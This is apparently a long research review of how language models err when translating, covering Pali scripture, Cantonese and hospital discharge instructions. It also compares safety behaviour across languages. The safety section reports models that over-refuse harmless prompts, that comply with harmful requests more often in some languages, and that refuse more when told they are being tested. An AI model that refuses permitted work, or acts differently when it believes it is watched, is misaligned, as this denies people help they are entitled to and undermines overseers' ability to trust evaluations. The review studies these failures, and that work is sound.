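Interpreters' error categories suit language models best when the models translate. Researchers have counted what recent models omit, add and change in written translations. Fewer have also assessed whether the errors could hurt anyone, and most who did so studied hospital discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home.

### What models get wrong in written translation

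In May 2026, four models each translated 1,700 passages of Pali scripture into English for *From Outliers to Errors*. Checking all 6,800 translations by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers first looked for unusual ones. A program converted each translation into numbers that represent its meaning and measured its distance from the average of three published human translations. The researchers flagged a translation if this distance was more than 1.5 times the human translators' average distance, which left 1,203 to judge.

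Three other language models then judged the flagged translations without being told which model had produced them. They rated an error as major if it would materially mislead someone who read only the translation. In one example, the daughters of Māra, the tempter in Buddhist stories, offer to capture the Buddha for their father, but the translation had them threatening to capture Māra himself.

Omission was the most common major error, with 52 of the 169 cases. But 48 of those came from one model, Grok 4.3:

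| Major error | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together |
|---|---|---|
| Omission or cutting a passage short | 48 | 4 |
| Wrong Buddhist term | 19 | 16 |
| Wrong person doing or receiving the action | 10 | 12 |
| Addition | 13 | 7 |
| Reversed negation | 13 | 5 |
| Abbreviated passage not written out | 10 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 116 | 53 |

Without Grok, omissions fall from 31% of major errors to 8%. The other three models' errors were mostly distortions, as were those of the best live interpreting systems in Ding's study. The researchers sent passages in batches and turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so Grok might omit less in ordinary use.

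The flagging method is probably also more likely to catch omissions than small but serious errors, because losing half a passage changes its overall meaning a great deal, while changing one number leaves most of it intact. One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, checked 200 translations below the threshold and found three major errors. At that rate, the 5,597 unflagged translations would contain about 80 more, although the sample is so small that the true number could be from about 30 to 240.

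The same researcher also tested the judges on 300 translations. The judges found 10 of the 15 major errors and wrongly rated five minor errors as major. They missed 36 of the 58 minor errors, so the study is much better evidence about major errors than about minor ones.

The models rarely made major errors on the same passage. In 132 of the 150 passages with a major error, only one model's translation contained one, as far as the judges could tell from the flagged versions. Someone who cannot read Pali could therefore detect many major errors by comparing two models' translations, but could not tell which translation was right.

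Older systems show a similar split between models that omit and models that distort. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) collected 900 English translations of Chinese sentences containing idioms, from nine systems mostly dating from 2023 and 2024. Native Chinese speakers found errors in 452 of them. The systems gave the wrong meaning in 128 cases, translated only part of the idiom in 105, translated it word for word in 90 and left it out in 74. One sentence described a plane carrying four passengers and an unwelcome snake. The translation made the snake one of the passengers and omitted "unwelcome".

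The open model mT0 often left idioms out completely, including at least 40% of those from Wikipedia. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mostly gave a wrong or partial meaning. Irrelevant additions were too rare for Yang and colleagues to analyse separately. Their annotators rated each error from 1 to 3 and gave the highest severity rating to every translation with more than one type of error.

### Why speech produces different errors

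In Ding's study, speech recognition caused most of the best system's major errors on Sunak's speech. A model that receives written text cannot make speech recognition errors, so distortions in its translations must have other causes, such as specialised vocabulary in the case of Pali.

A system translating text can often copy a person's name unchanged, but one translating speech first has to recognise it. In *Who Are We Talking About?*, Gaido, Negri and Turchi (2022) found that their systems for translating English speech got only 29% to 35% of the words in people's names right. In one case, "Jensen" became "Youngsen". Current speech systems are probably much better, but they still have to recognise the name first.

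Spontaneous speech also makes it harder to decide what counts as an omission. Ding gave systems lower marks for language quality if they translated a speaker's hesitations. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (Züfle, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) instead counted missing hesitations and false starts as errors. Its annotators marked 3,154 errors in translations into eight languages, and 1,098 of these were deletions of this kind.

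Züfle and colleagues argue that hesitations help listeners judge how a speaker feels. In their experiment, people who read cleaned-up transcripts rated the speakers' fear and sadness as somewhat stronger than people who read the full transcripts. That is a good reason to keep hesitations in testimony, but a weaker reason to keep them in a lecture. If one study counts dropped hesitations as omissions and another doesn't, the same machine output could have a high omission rate in the first and a low one in the second.

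### Number and kind of errors in Cantonese

A model could make more errors in a low-resource language than in a high-resource one, different kinds of errors, or both. Cantonese has over 80 million speakers but far less written text than Mandarin, because people use it mainly for speaking. In *SiniticMTError*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2025) used NLLB-200, a small translation model, to translate English sentences into both languages. They chose this model partly because it makes plenty of mistakes. Native speakers marked the errors and labeled an error major if it significantly changed the meaning of the sentence.

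| Errors per 100 sentences | Mandarin | Cantonese |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 187 | 632 |
| Major errors | 82 | 108 |
| Mistranslations | 115 | 213 |
| Omissions | 27 | 137 |
| Additions | 4 | 43 |
| Punctuation and similar errors | 7 | 166 |

The languages differed in both the number and the kind of errors. Cantonese had more than three times as many errors per sentence, but major errors were only about a third more common. Judging by the totals alone would greatly overstate how much more often Cantonese readers are misled.

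Punctuation explains part of this, since it made up 26% of the Cantonese errors and 4% of the Mandarin ones. The annotators counted missing punctuation as an omission, so some of the omissions in the table are just missing commas. The two languages also had different annotators, who may have distinguished minor from major errors differently. One small model produced all the translations, so the exact ratios are unlikely to hold for a current chatbot.

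### Harm from translated discharge instructions

A major error in these studies is one that changes the meaning of a text, whether or not the change could hurt anyone. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, rated possible harm directly. They divided 34 sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated every section into four languages.

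Other professional translators then scored the severity of the errors from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect), without knowing who or what had produced each version. Paediatricians decided the cases that the translators were unsure about. The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful, so that category includes errors that would only delay care.

| Share with a clinically impactful error | Sections: AI | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: AI | Whole instructions: professional |
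|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Azure AI Translator is a dedicated translation program, so these figures do not describe chatbots. The hospital chose it over a language model from OpenAI partly because staff feared that a language model would invent things.

A shortage of training text probably explains much of the Somali result, but it cannot explain why Chinese did worse than Vietnamese. The Chinese translators may have scored more strictly, since they also found the most errors in professional translations. Even in Spanish, about one in eight sets of professionally translated instructions had an impactful error, so a machine translation with an error is not necessarily worse than what patients receive now.

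Martos and colleagues did not count errors by type, but their examples show that errors of the same type can be harmless or dangerous. One omission dropped "on-call" from the title of a doctor to phone, which they scored as having no effect. Another dropped an instruction to take medicine when feeling unwell, which they scored as harming the patient. Among the substitutions, a feeding tube became a "test tube" in a warning to check its position, and "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". A reader would probably notice that "changes in poetry" was a mistake, but would have no way to tell that the instruction about medicine was missing.

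Language models have also done worst in languages with little text online. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o on translating 20 instructions from a children's hospital. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations and their risk of clinical harm without knowing where each translation came from.

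Brewster and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, its overall quality averaged 2.4 out of 5, against 3.6 for professionals. Its Arabic and Chinese translations were also generally below the professional standard, while its Spanish and Bengali translations were close to it. Researchers have usually classed Bengali as underrepresented online, so that label is not enough to predict how well a model will translate. These ratings are averages, so they do not show how many translations were dangerous.

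In the same study, professional linguists corrected GPT-4o's translations. The corrected versions were at least as good overall as fully professional ones and took 7 minutes each instead of 17. In Somali, however, they scored lower than professional translations for completeness and fluency. The linguists spent only about 4 minutes on each Somali text, compared with 11 on each Armenian one, although GPT-4o did badly in both languages. The linguists may have accepted too much of the Somali draft.

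Other studies found much less harm. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, and found potential for clinical harm in at most 6% of cases. The review *Beyond translation* reports that about 89% of Russian sentences were accurate for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate.

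For Chinese, Kong and colleagues' maximum of 6% is hard to reconcile with the 88% of instructions that had an impactful error in the Seattle study. The systems and texts differed, and the threshold for harm probably did too. The Seattle study counted an error as impactful if it might delay a phone call to a doctor, but other raters might not call such an error potentially harmful. The drop in the share of consequential errors between Flores's two studies of interpreters, from 63% to 18%, is similarly puzzling. Harm rates from different studies are therefore a poor basis for ranking translation systems.

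A count of zero harmful errors can also mislead when the sample is small. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, asked medical translators to check translations of four instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The translators found no potentially harmful errors by ChatGPT-4, but some by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, often involving abbreviations. However, they checked only 12 translations by ChatGPT-4. Even if one in five such translations contained a potentially harmful error, a sample of 12 would contain none about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

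### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024) reported that the rate of potentially clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole was 33.3% for ChatGPT and 8.3% for professionals. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) suggests that translation into Haitian Creole may have caught up with translation into Spanish in newer models. The study had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 medical documents into eight languages.

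The models translated each translation back into English, and a program scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, with a maximum score of 1. No person rated the translations. The average score was 0.955 for Haitian Creole, 0.950 for Tagalog and 0.954 for Spanish. Across all the languages, the difference between high- and low-resource languages was not statistically significant.

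This is good evidence that the models conveyed the general content, but weak evidence that the translations were safe. A translated leaflet that gives the wrong interval between doses would still be almost identical in meaning to the original. Gaido and colleagues note that common automatic scores are relatively insensitive to errors in names and numbers. In Yang and colleagues' study of idioms, no automatic score correlated with human ratings at more than about 0.48.

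The professional translations scored 0.92 to 0.94 on the same round trip, below Claude Opus 4.5's average of 0.987. Claude may have translated better than the professionals, or the method may favor literal translations, because a stiff, literal translation is easier to turn back into the original English than a natural one. When Anyaegbuna and colleagues compared the models' output directly with professional translations, the low-resource languages did score significantly lower (0.837 against 0.879).

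The documents were also easier than many that patients receive. They included cancer leaflets and vaccine information, which are usually well edited, whereas discharge instructions often contain a doctor's hurried notes. The only low-resource languages in the study were Tagalog and Haitian Creole, so it doesn't show whether translation has caught up in Somali and Armenian too.

Experts who rate possible harm directly may still measure something else. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, asked 50 radiologists to rate how ChatGPT (running GPT-5), DeepSeek and Gemini translated five reports. The radiologists rated eight qualities, including the safety of the wording. Gemini averaged 3.73 out of 5, DeepSeek 3.54 and ChatGPT 3.03.

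The ratings for the eight qualities all correlated above 0.90 with one another, so a low score for safety may mean only that a radiologist disliked the Arabic. The researchers also checked for one specific and dangerous error, confusing the left breast with the right, and found none in the 15 translations. This check measures less of the overall quality than the ratings do, but its result is much easier to interpret.

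### The same question in two languages

The study of refugees' questions compared answers with English ones, which may themselves be wrong. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) avoids this problem by judging answers against written clinical guidelines. The researchers asked language models matching clinical questions in English and Hausa, a major West African language, and two Hausa speakers scored the answers.

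All six models answered competently in English. In Hausa, a frontier model (one of the most capable available) still followed the guidelines on every form of question, including emergencies and leading questions. Weaker models did less well, and the researchers advise against relying on them for clinical guidance in any language where nobody has tested models at their level. This fits Anthropic's exam results in Yoruba, where the smaller Claude model lost much more of its English score than the larger one.

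A hospital that tests a frontier model in Hausa and then installs a cheaper one therefore learns little about what its patients will read. Testing the cheaper model in English would not help either, because the model would pass. The researchers add that the harm from refusals and obvious nonsense is partly self-limiting, unlike the harm from a fluent answer that gives the wrong treatment.

The scorers had no clinical qualifications, although the written guidelines reduced the need for them. Service errors also left fewer answers from the frontier model than from the others. For one question, the researchers could not clearly separate confused Hausa vocabulary from bad medical advice. Researchers who study interpreting face the same difficulty when classifying an error as false fluency or substitution.

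*HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical answers, keeps these judgments apart. Raters score whether the medical content is appropriate, then separately score how likely and severe the harm would be if someone relied on the answer. They record language problems as present or absent instead of scoring style. An awkward but safe answer can therefore get a good harm score, which may not have been possible with the overlapping ratings in the Arabic study. But the harm scale still combines severity with likelihood, so a remote chance of death and a high chance of serious injury can get the same score.

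### Invented facts

A model has less opportunity to invent facts when it translates than when it answers a question. Additions made up only 20 of the 169 major errors in the Pali translations. Additions were ten times as frequent in Cantonese as in Mandarin, which might suggest that models invent more in low-resource languages.

An addition is not always an invented fact. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model translated "The weather is beautiful today" into Mandarin with "I think" added, and the annotators marked this as a major error. The addition makes a statement sound like an opinion, which could matter in court, but it doesn't introduce a false claim, such as directing someone to a clinic that does not exist. To compare invented facts across languages, a coder would have to separate false claims from harmless extra words and from changes of tone.

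The questions also have to be equally clear in every language. For *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of how trustworthy models are in healthcare, reviewers scored samples of the translated material out of 5. Arabic averaged 4.65 and Swahili 3.41, so a model that made up more information in Swahili might have done so partly because the questions were worse. French scored only 3.47, although it has far more text online than Swahili. Either the French translations were poor or the French reviewers were strict, and both would distort a comparison between languages.

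## Refusals and safety behaviour across languages

Many safety tests report an unsafe rate, the share of a model's answers that a judge labels unsafe. A model can have a low unsafe rate in Hausa because it recognises harmful requests or because it can barely write the language.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that could barely write Hausa. Before further training, the model refused all 500 harmful requests the researchers gave it in Hausa, so its unsafe rate would have been 0%, the best possible score. But an AI judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality and only 0.4% as high quality, and many replies had little to do with the request. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests.

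To avoid this, a test has to count four outcomes separately:

- harmful compliance
- over-refusal
- a safe and useful answer, which for a harmful request usually means a clear refusal
- unusable output, which is garbled, in the wrong language or off the point

Interpreters' error categories do not fit harmful compliance or over-refusal, but unusable output has a partial counterpart in false fluency.

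### When models neither help nor refuse

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, sorted answers to harmful requests into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", which neither help nor refuse. These are the rates when they put the requests plainly, in English and in six African languages:

| | Harmful: English | Harmful: African languages | Refused: English | Refused: African languages | Deflected: English | Deflected: African languages |
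|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |

On average, harmful answers were only slightly more common in the African languages than in English. The refusal rate fell by about 15 percentage points, and deflections replaced nearly all of the lost refusals. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than twice as many harmful answers in the African languages as in English.

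Akinode and colleagues treat deflection mainly as a sign that the model did not understand. This cannot always be right, because Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English requests, which it presumably understood. Some deflections may be tactful changes of subject, which would be acceptable answers.

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, found even more answers of this kind. Their judge decided separately whether a model had refused and whether its answer was harmful. In Hindi, three open models refused 43.8% of requests and gave harmful answers to 6.1%, so about half of the responses were neither refusals nor harmful. One model replied to a harmful request in Kannada with facts about the region's silk and sandalwood.

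The researchers write that this unclassified share is much smaller in English, but their table shows that it is the same. Refusals and harmful answers add up to 44.0% in both languages, with 39.3% refusals and 4.7% harmful answers in English and 22.0% of each in Gujarati. Many of the unclassified answers may be due to the prompts, half of which came from a dataset that the researchers say mostly produced misdirected replies.

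Unusable output is much more common in small models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* examined replies to harmful requests in Lao and Haitian Creole when models had not used a search tool. About 97% of the replies from two models with 27 to 31 billion parameters were real refusals. For a model with 3 billion parameters, only 22.2% of replies in Lao and 20.0% in Haitian Creole were real refusals. Most of its other replies showed that it had misunderstood the request or could not answer in the language.

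*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) scored safety and language quality separately in ten African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna's language score fell from 99.0 out of 100 in English to 86.2, but its safety score fell only from 98.8 to 96.7. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, dropped from 74.1 to 8.4 for language and from 76.0 to 32.2 for safety. The researchers call many of the weaker models' replies "incidental non-assistance", meaning the models failed to help because they wrote badly, not because they had recognised a danger.

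### Splitting a safety failure into its causes

A model may fail because it is weak in general, because the request is hard to recognise as harmful, or because of the language, and a count of outcomes does not show which. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. If many students answer many exam questions, examiners can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and the right answer is a refusal.

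The researchers used MultiJail, an existing test with 315 prompts, each in English and nine other languages. They ran 16 commercial models, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe.

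Their equation gives the probability of a safe answer:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | Meaning | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness | Model |
| δ | How much more or less robust the model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | Prompt |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every prompt | Language |
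| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ would predict | Prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones | Prompt |

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

Suppose α = 2, θ = 2 and β = 0. The probability of a safe answer in English is then σ(4), or 98%. In Swahili, the model might be slightly less robust (δ = −0.3) and the language slightly harder (γ = 0.2), which lowers the probability to σ(3), or 95%. If this prompt also has a gap of τ = 1.5 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%. An average over all prompts could easily hide such a gap.

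If models fail more often in Thai, Thai may be harder in general (γ), or many individual prompts may have gaps in Thai (τ). To separate these explanations, the researchers choose 40 prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages and keep τ close to zero for them. They also assume that τ is small for most other prompts, so their finding that gaps are concentrated in relatively few prompts depends partly on that assumption. In a simulation where half of the prompts had realistic gaps, 27% of the 40 chosen prompts had gaps.

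Zhang and colleagues do not calculate what share of the failures each factor explains. The closest evidence is how well different factors predict answers that the researchers had held back:

| Prediction based on | Score |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.529 |
| Model | 0.701 |
| Model and language | 0.711 |
| Prompt and language | 0.894 |
| The equation without τ | 0.887 |
| The full equation | 0.939 |

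The score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Language alone is barely better than guessing. Model and language together reach 0.711, and adding information about each prompt, which gives the equation without τ, raises the score to 0.887. This suggests that the prompt's difficulty matters most. The gap specific to a prompt and language adds about 0.05 more. These increases are not exact measures of each factor's contribution, because they depend on the order in which the factors are added.

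The equation also scored 0.875 on languages that the researchers had left out when fitting it. So most of what determines whether these commercial models refuse a prompt is the same in every language. Large gaps between languages remain for some prompts, particularly those about theft and weapons, although mistranslation explains a few of the largest.

The results may not apply to weaker models. Zhang and colleagues treated incoherent answers as missing data, which affected only 0.7% of their data. The same rule could have removed much of the Hausa model's data, including the evidence that its problem was with Hausa. The study also cannot measure over-refusal, because all of its prompts are supposed to be harmful. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 check the wording, it rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or open to a benign reading. A model that refuses those prompts is scored as robust,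 though it may just be overcautious.

### Where English is the least safe language

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. The count exaggerates how many models behave this way because it includes the same models at different settings. When Zhang and colleagues used one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models.

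The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts explains little of this difference. An audit found signs of misunderstanding in about 4% of Grok's Javanese answers and under 1% of its English ones. Removing these answers raised the unsafe rate in Javanese to 16.1%, still well below the English rate. The researchers suggest that safety filters may react more readily to words from low-resource languages, but they have not tested this.

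English was also the least safe language for some models in M-ALERT, a test with about 15,000 prompts in each of five European languages. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's English answers were safe, against 98.8% to 99.4% in the other four languages. In the propaganda category, 55.1% of its English answers were safe, compared with 97.8% in Spanish. This may be because the program that judged the answers is better at recognising propaganda in English.

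Other weaknesses affected only one language. The older Llama 3 8B gave safe answers to 67.7% of Italian prompts about tax crime, compared with 93% or more in German, Spanish and French. This weakness is not visible in its overall Italian score of 95.5%.

Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, tested older models in 12 languages, with some prompts translated and others collected from native sources. A lower vulnerability score is better:

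| | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Thai | Hungarian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 23.4 |

The amount of text available in a language does not predict these scores well. Claude did much better in Thai than in Chinese, which has far more text. Claude and GPT-4o both did badly in Chinese, Korean, Hungarian and Bengali, perhaps because the prompts in those languages were harder. Harder prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen, a Chinese model, did better in Chinese and Korean than in English.

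Refusal rates also depend on whether a model is told that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compared four models' responses when they were told that researchers were testing them and when they were told that they were in real use. The test message raised refusals of harmful prompts by 10.6 percentage points in English and by an average of 14.4 points across five Indian languages. If a model can detect that it is being tested, its measured refusal rate may be higher than in real use, and the error may be larger outside English.

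### The English refusal signal in four African languages

Some researchers look for the effects of safety training inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states that small open models produced for prompts in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili.

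For English, they took the average hidden state for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They call the result the English refusal direction, because earlier research had linked such a direction to refusals. They then calculated the same difference for each African language and measured how much of the English signal it retained. For Twi, the calculation is:

retained signal = (English difference · Twi difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference) × 100%

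The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. If the English difference were (4, 0) and the Twi difference (0.2, 3), the retained signal would be 0.8 ÷ 16, or 5%. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, harmful prompts retained less than 10% of the English signal. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. In six of the 11, the figure was slightly negative, so harmful prompts shifted the model a little away from the English refusal direction. Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture usually made little difference.

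A model can have a low figure and still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the example, the Twi difference points in another direction from the English one but is three-quarters as long, so the model still represents the two kinds of prompt very differently. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models represent harm in these languages but fail to act on it. The paper calculates a separate direction for each of 23 languages and tests whether adding or removing it changes refusals. Oppong and colleagues made no such intervention and describe their evidence as correlational.

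A low figure also does not show how often a model will give a harmful answer. Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1%. It was 3.6% in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. These probabilities do not match the internal signal, because Hausa retained almost none of the English signal in any model, while Swahili had the strongest signal. However, the probabilities are averages over several models, so there could be a closer link within one of them. They also miss refusals that use unexpected words or another language.

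The native speakers who read the answers found both harmful compliance and unusable output. Mistral complied with a harmful request in correct, coherent Swahili, so it had clearly understood the request. AfriqueQwen, a model adapted for African languages, inserted Bible verses into its Twi answers, and Qwen 2.5 drifted into Chinese and Japanese when answering in Amharic. All of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

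### Whether a garbled answer is safe

People who speak several languages often mix them in one sentence, and models can mishandle such sentences. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a volunteer project that tested Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on harmful prompts mixing English with Hindi or Romanian. About 30% of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Some were in the wrong language, some were incoherent, and some treated the prompt as a text to translate. The volunteers gave these answers their own label, "confused".

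A test with only two labels would have counted 96% of the model's answers as safe, although only 66% were genuine refusals and the other 30% were confused answers. The volunteers claim only that nobody can predict whether a better model would refuse the prompts that got confused answers or comply with them, not that those answers are unsafe.

Akinode and colleagues found that models deflected less often when English was added to prompts in African languages, presumably because the models could interpret the English parts. The effect of mixing languages may depend on how well a model handles the added language.

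Studies treat unusable answers to harmful requests in very different ways:

| Study or type of test | How it treats an unusable answer |
|---|---|
| A test with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels | Counts it as safe |
| *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* | Counts it as a refusal, but rates its quality separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Treats it as missing data |
| Azime and colleagues | Often gives it low scores for both safety and language |
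| Akinode and colleagues | Counts it as a deflection |
| Cohere Labs | Counts it as confused |

The same garbled sentence could therefore improve a model's safety score in one study, lower it in another and disappear from a third.

When an interpreter says *embarazada* ("pregnant") for "embarrassed", an error of false fluency, the listener has no reason to doubt it, whereas obvious gibberish at least warns the reader that something has gone wrong. For a legitimate question, gibberish is therefore usually less dangerous than a fluent mistake, provided that the reader can ask again or ask someone else. A person who needs to know immediately whether a child has swallowed a dangerous dose may not have time to do either.

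A garbled answer to a harmful request prevents harm on that occasion, but it is not evidence that the model can recognise harm. Similarly, an interpreter who garbles a threat because she has not understood it has not shown good judgement, and she might garble a doctor's warning in the same way.

This kind of protection may also disappear as models improve. Akinode and colleagues report results for one set of harmful prompts adapted to local settings. Grok 3 deflected 50.2% of the Amharic prompts, refused 36.7% and gave harmful answers to 13.1%. The newer Grok 4.3 deflected 27.4%, refused 54.2% and gave harmful answers to 18.4%. More refusals account for about three-quarters of the fall in deflections, and more harmful answers account for the rest. These figures are rough, because the automated judge agreed with native speakers on just 57% of Amharic answers in a separate check.

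### Over-refusal by language

There is less evidence on over-refusal outside English, and no language is consistently worst. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral prompts about groups of people in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 of the English prompts, most of them about race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

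The researchers suspect that GPT-5.2 had learned to react to particular English words. Because the prompts were harmless, Swahili speakers were better served. But if the model refuses because of English wording, it may fail to refuse harmful requests in Swahili. In Akinode and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 refused most harmful requests in African languages, so any such weakness is far from total.

Spanish shows the opposite pattern. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rewrite hateful text without the hate, a legitimate task that requires them to read offensive words. The models wrongly refused substantially more often in Spanish, and text length did not explain the difference.

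*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found no clear effect of language on refusals. Its researchers changed the language of parts of harmless prompts and compared how often four models refused. Refusal rates fell by as much as 8 percentage points and rose by as much as 6, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The test had only 50 usable prompts, so a single changed answer moved the rate by 2 points, and the test could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points.

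Some methods cannot detect over-refusal in languages other than English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) started with a program that recognises refusals by looking for English phrases. The researchers had to add French and German phrases, which they took from models' answers in those languages instead of translating the English list. With the original program, a model that refused every harmless question in French could have appeared never to refuse. The researchers describe over-refusal in languages such as French and German as underexplored.

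Screening programs make both kinds of error too. In African languages, Azime and colleagues found that Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others they tested were more likely to flag harmless ones. Two services that use the same chatbot with different screening programs could therefore have opposite problems in Yoruba.

A low rate of over-refusal is also weak evidence that a model is helpful if its answers are unusable. The Hausa model was unhelpful on about three-quarters of harmless requests, often because it could not respond properly in Hausa. Loosening its refusal rules would not have helped in those cases.

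### Missing crisis and medical warnings

Safety scores show even less about whether a model leaves out a warning. Someone who mentions suicide may need a crisis line's number, and a plain refusal does not provide one. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' study gave its top score to any clear refusal, whether or not the answer offered an alternative. The models in the study gave safe answers to 94.6% of prompts about self-harm, one of the highest rates of any category, but that figure does not show how many of those answers directed the person to help.

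M-ALERT comes closest to measuring how models respond to people at risk in different languages. Most of the models that Friedrich and colleagues describe in detail gave safe answers to nearly all of the prompts about suicide. The exception was Aya 23 8B, whose answers were judged safe 81.0% of the time in German, 61.5% in English and 56.9% in Spanish. In a category about extreme thinness, its rate was 88.5% in English but 42.6% in French. The judge would probably also have classified a reply that politely changed the subject as safe.

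A judge looking for dangerous instructions might also miss the omission of a medical warning. For example, Gemini listed herbal remedies for a refugee with possible tuberculosis, and the judge might find no dangerous instructions in that list even if the advice to see a doctor were missing.

Ning and colleagues partly address this by also scoring how helpful an answer is, including whether it gives necessary guidance, for all but the most severe prompts. But a single helpfulness score may not show that an answer left out a crisis line's phone number. Coders can find that omission only if their list of requirements includes a crisis line that works in the user's country and has staff who speak the user's language.

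## Errors made by the test itself

Testing a model in several languages usually involves two translation steps. First, a person or a program translates the prompts, most often from English. Then a judge has to understand each answer and apply rules written in English, or a program translates the answers into English for the judge. Either step can produce the errors that the test is meant to detect. A translator who drops the word "not" from a prompt commits an omission, as does a judge who skips half of an answer, and both mistakes affect the model's score.

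### Mistranslated questions

Exam questions show the effect most clearly, because each has a known right answer. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined questions that the program DeepL had translated from English into other European languages. Up to eight models answered each of 651 translated questions and its English original. The questions covered science, maths, and general and professional knowledge.

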